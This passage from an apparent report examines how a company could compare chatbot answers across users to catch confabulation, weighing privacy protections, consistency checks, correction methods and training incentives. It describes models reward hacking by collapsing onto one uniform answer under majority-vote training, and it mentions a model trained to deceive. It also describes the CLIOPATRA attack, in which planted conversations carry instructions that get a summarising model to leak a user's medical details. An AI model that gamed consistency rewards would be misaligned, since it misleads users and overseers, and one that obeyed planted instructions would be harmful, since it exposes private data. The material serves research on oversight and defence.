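The simplest protection is a *minimum group size*, a rule that the company reports nothing about a group with fewer than a set number of users. According to *CLIOPATRA*, OpenAI publishes findings about ChatGPT use only when they cover at least 100 users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic decided to raise its own minimums substantially after outside auditors linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, though not to any person.

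Whether a minimum group size hides disagreement depends on what the company counts. Suppose each *answer* needs at least 50 users before it appears in a report. If 1,000 people ask a question and 5% of them get a conflicting answer, that answer will fall below the minimum about half the time, and the chatbot will look consistent. A careful reader might still detect the missing answer by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations reported as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", which reveals that the remaining one was "high". A privacy reviewer would want to prevent this kind of inference, but doing so would also remove the evidence of disagreement that the overseer is looking for.

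The report would lose less data if it required 50 users for each *question* and then published every answer, even one that a single user received. This seems reasonably safe for treaty dates, because the private fact is that someone asked, and the date they got was a matter of chance. It is less safe when the answer depended on information the chatbot had about the person. Either way, the report omits a question that only five people asked.

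### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would look nearly the same with or without any one person's data. A procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two pools $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one person's participation can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. If each person adds at most one to a count, the company can achieve this by adding *Laplace noise* to the count. This is a random number that is usually close to zero but sometimes large. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 2.8 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

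Suppose five users ask a chatbot when a treaty was signed, and it tells four of them 1951 and one of them 1953. The company can't publish counts only for the years it gave users, because listing 1953 would reveal that someone got that answer. It therefore publishes a count for every plausible year, with random noise added to each. The count for 1953 might be 3 or −2, and so might the count for a year that nobody was given.

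An overseer could choose to believe only answers whose noisy counts exceed 7.8. An answer that nobody got would pass this threshold 1% of the time. The table shows how often the minority answer would pass.

| Users who asked | True split | Chance that the minority answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 16 to 4 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 95 to 5 | 12% |
| 100 | 80 to 20 | 99.9% |

With five users, the disagreement can't be reliably detected, because the real minority answer passes the threshold hardly more often than an answer that appears in no transcript. Yet the threshold isn't very strict. If the list has a hundred plausible years, about one answer that appears in no transcript would pass for each question.

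The guarantee also weakens as more counts include the same person. If someone appears in ten such counts, the combined level is $\varepsilon = 5$, which allows their data to make a result up to 148 times as likely. A heavy user might ask far more than ten factual questions in a month.

Differential privacy works much better for totals across a topic. Suppose users get conflicting answers to 300 out of 10,000 questions about treaties. If the company lets each user count towards only one question, one person can create or remove at most one conflict, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 is enough. The published total might be 297 or 304. From that, an overseer could learn that the chatbot is unreliable on treaties, but not which dates it gets wrong.

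### Secure hardware and consent

Secure hardware protects against a different risk, that staff or intruders will read the transcripts while a program compares them. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The program could then compare complete transcripts and find a conflict between just two users.

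However, the hardware doesn't limit what the program's output reveals. If the program reports that two people got different opening dates for a clinic in a village of 100, their neighbours might guess who asked. The company would need to set a minimum group size or add noise before publishing, with the drawbacks already described. Staff also couldn't open the two transcripts to check that the questions matched. This is a serious loss because, in the earlier example of a log audit, false matches produced more reported conflicts than real matches did.

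Requiring consent leaves the transcripts intact but shrinks the pool. Two users' transcripts can be compared only if both agree, so if 10% of users consent, independently of what they ask, 1% of the possible pairs remain. For a question that five people asked, the chance that at least two of them have consented is about 8%. Users who consent may also differ from those who refuse, as with donated transcripts. A user who agrees to share a conversation about a sick relative also can't consent on the relative's behalf.

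### Attacks on systems that summarise conversations

Grouping and summarising conversations can protect privacy less than it appears to. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack in which someone who knows a few facts about a user plants similar conversations so that the system groups them with the user's. The group then reaches the minimum size even though it contains only one genuine user, and instructions in the planted text lead the summarising model to reveal that user's details.

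The researchers tested this on a local copy of Clio by mixing artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. When Claude models ran the system, one version of the attack guessed only when it was confident. It named the disease of 17% of the targets and was right every time. In a separate test across four model families, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease.

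The attack was much harder in a larger pool of 100,000 conversations, where an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 2% of the targets. Anthropic considers the risk far smaller than that in practice, because attackers would not know when a study was sampling conversations, and their planted ones would have to get through random selection and human review. Auditors from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* objects that the audit did not consider planted conversations, and that a researcher involved in a study, or an acquaintance, could have the knowledge and motive to plant them.

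Lowering the minimum group size to catch rare questions would make an audit for contradictions easier to attack than the pilot. An attacker would have to get 49 planted conversations into the right group to meet a minimum of 50, but only one to meet a minimum of two.

The same researchers also attacked Urania, a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 25$, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. This is a large improvement, even though the guarantee is extremely weak in theory ($e^{25}$ is about 72 billion). But Urania is already much less useful at this level, for instance because it covers fewer topics. *CLIOPATRA* notes that such losses are often greatest for unusual cases.

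### Why rare questions suffer most

Models confabulate most on obscure questions, which few users ask. Privacy protections such as a minimum group size or added noise hide these questions first, so they also remove the contradictions most likely to come from confabulation. The popular questions remain, but a model's errors on those are more likely to be the same for everyone.

This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic's privacy rules treat it as a harm if a report reveals something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation. Few people have any reason to ask about that congregation's finances, which makes such a question both rare and revealing.

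Many rare questions aren't private. Hardly anyone asks for the capital of Irion County, and someone who does reveals very little. A minimum group size excludes this question along with one about a neighbour's bankruptcy, because it depends only on how many people asked. An overseer who could separate harmless rare questions from revealing ones would recover much of the signal lost this way.

### Comparing answers without a pool

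Users' own devices could do some of the comparing. The company might send out a list of questions with the answers its chatbot usually gives, and each device would check the user's past conversations against it. A user who had been told that the treaty dated from 1953 would learn that most people were told 1951, and nobody else would learn anything. But this would work only if the treaty was on the list, so this method too favours common questions.

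If the company wanted to know how many devices found a conflict, it would need more noise than if it counted the conflicts itself. In a standard method called randomised response, each device answers truthfully with a set probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that probability is 62%. For 10,000 devices, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 198, compared with 2.8 for the company's own count. The method makes most sense for a group of users who don't trust the company. The company usually has the transcripts on its servers anyway.

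Pooling conversations that were public from the start doesn't expose secrets, though the GDPR still applies to personal data that people have published. Grok's replies on X are the best example, but they are mostly about the news. WildChat covers more kinds of conversation, but Anthropic found that it leans towards casual and creative use, and that some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Neither source contains many repeated questions about obscure facts.

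The most promising option is to rerun single questions from the logs and discard the rest of each conversation. This works even for questions that few users asked, and it separates each question from the accumulated details that Ko and colleagues' agent used to name someone.

Some questions will still identify people, and a model can't reliably filter them out. In the *CLIOPATRA* tests, an older and fairly small Claude model was told to leave personal details out of its descriptions of medical conversations, but it included the person's gender in 53% of them and the disease in 49%. A cautious company could start with narrow categories, such as dates of public events, and accept that it will miss false answers about private individuals. More careful rewriting may eventually allow other categories. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, describe a system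 that masks revealing details, rebuilds the text around them and tests the result against a simulated attacker. Agents with web search identified fewer people from its output than from the output of the other tested methods without a formal privacy guarantee.

For questions about public facts, then, the fifth premise is fairly secure, but mainly because the company no longer has to pool users' answers. Without pooling, it loses the context of users' real conversations. A company could keep a few details of each conversation, such as the language and whether the user had already suggested an answer, and rerun the question in an invented conversation with the same details. It would still miss any influence that nobody thought to record.

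## From a contradiction to a correction

Whether a company pools its users' answers or reruns their questions, it gets pairs of answers that can't both be true. The argument's sixth premise is that such a pair can lead to a correction.

### Why contradictions appeal to overseers

*Scalable oversight* is the supervision of AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check piece by piece. With chatbots, the problem is mostly size. A librarian could check the date of almost any treaty, but not a million dates a day. Some output is also too difficult to check, such as a forecast for 2035, which nobody can verify yet. Contradictions help with both problems, since an overseer can often see that two answers are incompatible without knowing the correct answer.

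Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the model's answers are related in the same way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

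They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Any amateur knows that rotating or mirroring a chessboard with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

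GPT-4 was much less consistent when it forecast events. On a scale from 0 to 1, its forecasts broke the consistency rules by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of questions paired with their opposites, 12.5% of reworded questions and 58.8% of questions that tested Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities. Random variation accounted for under a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test, so asking each question repeatedly in the same words would have missed most of them.

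Comparing answers to related questions could also make a pool of conversations more useful, since few users ask the same obscure question but their questions often overlap. If a chatbot tells one user that a minister signed a treaty in 1951 and another that she died in 1949, the answers conflict even though the questions differ. A program that compares only equivalent questions would miss this conflict, but finding such pairs among millions of conversations would be even harder than matching equivalent questions.

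### Checks on AI forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten checks and measured each violation by how much money a gambler could win from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A bet against either party costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if that party loses. Someone who makes both bets spends 80 cents and is certain to receive a dollar.

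Their measure uses a market in which prices move as the gambler bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This profit is zero when $p + q = 1$ and about 0.04 for the two parties. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit reached 0.01, roughly what probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

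More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. With all ten checks combined, inconsistency and the Brier score correlated at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the check on opposites fell as low as −0.36 on another. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

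Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the gambler's profit. The adjusted forecasts passed more of the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or get closer to the real outcomes. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the checks perfectly, but its forecasts would be useless.

Newer models pass the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them, including one that compares an outcome with another that it implies. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) therefore gave seven current models harder tests. In one task, a model reads reports about a claim and the past record of each source. In separate conversations, Potash asks how likely the claim is, how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim would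 be if that source were careful or careless. The last three answers can be combined into a second estimate of the claim's probability, which should equal the direct one.

The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from each model's own combined estimates by less than two percentage points on average. Three of the other models had substantial inconsistencies that persisted across rewordings. In every model, the direct answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times as much error when the two estimates clashed. Potash points out that part of this is automatic, because two estimates can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth.

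### Which answer is false

Potash's results also show why a contradiction doesn't identify which answer is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself, the combined estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was better on average. An overseer who learned from Gemini to trust the combined estimate would get worse answers on average from the other two models.

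Both answers may also be false. Gemma typically gave the correct answer to a semantic illusion 17% of the time. At that rate, if wrong answers never matched each other, both answers would be false in 71% of conflicts between two users. If users get four incompatible answers, at least three are false, and possibly all four.

The overseer also can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the model lacks the right date or abandoned it to agree with a user.

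### Ways to decide

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of resolving conflicts on 1,587 forecasting questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite, and a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered them all. The table shows how each method changed the forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, and its inconsistency across sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen.

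| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Have a specially trained model reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction and made the forecasts worse. The trained model did best because it used the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers. Without the reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. It had also learned from past questions with known outcomes, and the method depends on that training to settle conflicts that have no reference answer.

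Averaging works for probabilities but not for most facts. If half of the users are told that the treaty dates from 1951 and the other half are told 1953, nobody should conclude that it dates from 1952. The equivalent for facts is to take the majority answer, which fails if the correct answer is in the minority, for example because the chatbot repeats the same error to most users.

Looking the answer up is the most dependable method. It fails when no good source exists, as with many obscure subjects, or when a web page repeats the same mistake. If the company can look answers up automatically, it could also check them without waiting for a contradiction. Contradictions would then mainly help it choose which answers to check first.

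Experts can weigh poor sources against each other, but their time is expensive and they often disagree too, as the fact-checkers did in Renault and colleagues' study of Grok.

Checking answers with a second model costs far less. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) finds that, on MMLU exam questions, a model of the same size from another family detects errors as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, a stronger model does better, presumably because it has learned facts that the first model lacks. Invented dates and names are more like the TriviaQA errors, and a company with one of the strongest chatbots may not find a model that has learned more facts to check it.

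The models may also share the error. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana asked pairs of models from a set of 15 open models to judge the same claims. On three sets of claims about short texts, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On simple statements, such as those about which of two numbers is larger, the figure was below 3%.

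Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each of two models accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%. Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe to read models' verdicts from their internal activations, and found correlations of about 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With errors correlated that strongly, both models would accept 9.8% of false claims if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they didn't. Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps less than choosing a more accurate one.

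An overseer can catch some shared errors by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that a treaty was signed before 1952 and also that it wasn't, both are wrong about one of those claims. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look exactly like agreement on the truth.

### Correcting without settling the dispute

The company doesn't always have to find out which answer is right. If the chatbot has told some users 1951 and others 1953, the company can make it search the web when asked about that treaty, or say that it isn't sure. For an obscure fact with no good source, admitting uncertainty may be the only honest correction.

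Companies can train this behaviour more generally. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft an answer, generate and answer a related question, check whether the two answers agree, and then decide whether to respond. To avoid teaching the models false facts, they excluded hallucinated drafts from the text the models learned to reproduce. Hallucination rates fell by 9.7% to 53.3%, while recall fell by only 0.4% to 5.7%.

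Abstaining has a drawback when the disagreement is small. If a chatbot gives the right date to 95% of users, a blanket "I'm not sure" would deprive them of it to protect the other 5%. A search would serve both groups better.

None of this reaches the users who already have the wrong date. To tell them, the company must know who received it, so it must have kept more than the question. The most private method in the previous section keeps only the question, which is a drawback, especially for medical or voting information.

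### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an overseer sorts conversations into 10,000 groups, each about one question, and flags every group with a conflict. The chatbot is confabulating in 5% of the groups. Conflicts appear in 70% of those groups and in 10% of the others, where the answers may differ for legitimate reasons (for example, the users are in different places). The overseer therefore flags 350 groups correctly (70% of 500) and 950 wrongly (10% of 9,500), so only 27% of the flags are right. The overseer also misses the other 150 groups in which the chatbot is confabulating.

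If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, all 1,300 take about 217 hours, or 37 minutes per confabulation found. This is still much faster than checking groups at random, which would take 200 minutes per confabulation.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common confabulation is. If it affects only 1% of groups, about 7% of the flags are right. At 20%, which might be realistic for obscure biographies, 64% are right.

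Filtering by question type can help even more. Suppose the overseer keeps only questions that have one answer, which doesn't change over time or from user to user. This leaves 4,000 groups, including 400 of the 500 confabulated ones, and innocent conflicts now appear in only 2% of the sound groups.

| Groups examined | Confabulated groups | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
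| All 10,000 | 500 | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| 4,000 with one stable answer | 400 | 280 | 72 | 80% |

The overseer gives up 70 true flags to avoid 878 false ones, and finding each confabulation takes under 13 minutes. The filtered numbers are assumptions, but the improvement is large enough to remain even if they are off by a fair amount.

Ranking flags by potential harm changes which mistakes get corrected. Suppose one flag in ten concerns medicine, law or voting, and the staff have time to check 130 flags. In random order, they would find about 35 confabulations, only three or four of them on those subjects. If they checked those subjects first, all 35 would be on them, provided that 27% of the flags there were also correct. That would require innocent conflicts to be equally common on those subjects, which is doubtful because the right answer about a drug or a voting deadline often depends on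 the user. If innocent conflicts appear in 20% of the sound groups on these subjects, only 16% of the flags are correct. Checking them first may still be worthwhile, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong treaty date.

The assumed detection rate of 70% may be too high. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax questions, some of which contained contradictory facts. Disagreement between three runs flagged 11% to 35% of the contradictory questions and 3% to 14% of the clean ones. If 5% of questions were contradictory, 38% of flags would be correct at the most favourable rates (35% and 3%). When asked directly to look for a contradiction, the four strongest models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictory questions. However, the fault was in the questions, not in the models' knowledge, and four of the six models ran at temperature zero, which leaves little room for their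 answers to vary.

### When agreement becomes the target

A company that counts contradictions will be tempted to reduce the count. The most direct way is to reward the model during training for giving the same answer each time. Several research teams have tried this on math problems.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem. They rewarded each solution whose final answer matched the most common one, whether or not that answer was correct. At first, the model's accuracy on new problems rose, roughly doubling at its peak, and on two of three training sets it matched a model trained with the correct answers.

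On the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree.

In a clear example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on majority votes answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct answer each time, but it gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

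Such absurd answers would be easy to spot in a chatbot, but a plausible wrong answer given to every user would be harder to notice. Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1951 in 40% of conversations, to 1953 in 35% and to 1948 in 25%, and the correct year is 1953. Two users get different dates 66% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is correct. After enough training, the model would tell every user 1951. The contradictions would disappear, but the share of users given a false date would rise from 65% to 100%.

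This doesn't always happen, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why. Each training step combines the lessons from many problems. If the majority is wrong on several of them for unrelated reasons, the errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels didn't change the overall direction of training, but reversing the same share by a common rule did. Majority voting should therefore fail when the errors have something in common, as with popular misconceptions.

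The cancellation probably helps less with isolated facts than with mathematics. A model that improves at algebra on one problem can use the skill on the next, but it can't work out when one treaty was signed from the dates of others.

Researchers have found ways to delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, or took the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement between differently worded versions of a question, and its accuracy stayed stable where ordinary majority voting collapsed. But this agreement doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats in every version. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness."

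### Keeping the signal for audits

A company can use contradictions to choose which facts to check, without training on the contradictions themselves. If conversations disagree about the date of a treaty, the company can look up the date and reward the model for getting it right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows that rewards based on outside sources can work. When a model was rewarded only if its whole answer agreed with retrieved documents, hallucination in long answers fell by 39.3%.

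Training on the truth can also reduce contradictions as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecaster trained on real outcomes. Its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, but its violations on opposites rose by 46%, so a drop in one kind of contradiction doesn't guarantee a drop in another.

This reply is sound, but maintaining the separation takes discipline. A company that never trains on contradictions might still build ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest contradictions. That favours versions that repeat their errors, though much more weakly than a direct reward would. A manager with a target for reducing contradictions might also store one answer to each common question, whether or not it is right.

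To detect this, the company could track the model's accuracy on a set of questions with independently checked answers, alongside the contradiction count. If contradictions fall but accuracy doesn't rise, the model's answers have probably become more uniform rather than more truthful. Outsiders would need access to both figures, since a low contradiction count alone would look like success.

### Rewarding informative answers

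*Peer prediction* pays people based on how much their report helps to predict someone else's, rather than on whether the two agree. Economists developed it for situations such as product reviews, where nobody can verify a report directly.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this for language models. A separate model, the expert, first estimates how likely it is that one participant will give a certain answer, $A_t$. It then sees another participant's answer, $A_s$, and estimates again. The participant who gave $A_s$ earns

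$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If the expert's estimate rises from 25% to 75%, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If every participant always answers "0", the expert soon expects this and learns nothing from seeing it again, so the reward is zero. This removes the incentive behind the collapse in majority-vote training.

Under certain assumptions, including that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium that pays at least as well as any other. However, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that under the original method from 2005, uninformative answers can form equilibria that pay just as well.

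Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then recovered most of its lost accuracy by retraining it with peer-prediction scores from an expert model about a sixtieth of its size. But the method works best on subjects that require reasoning. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80. In general knowledge, the category that includes errors such as invented dates and names, it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

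Peer prediction can also fail when too many participants mislead in the same way. In one test with four participants, the expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher. Instances of one chatbot share the same weights, and if they have all learned the same misconception, one instance's false answer predicts the others' answers very well. Rewarding honest reporting could discourage a chatbot from bluffing, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.
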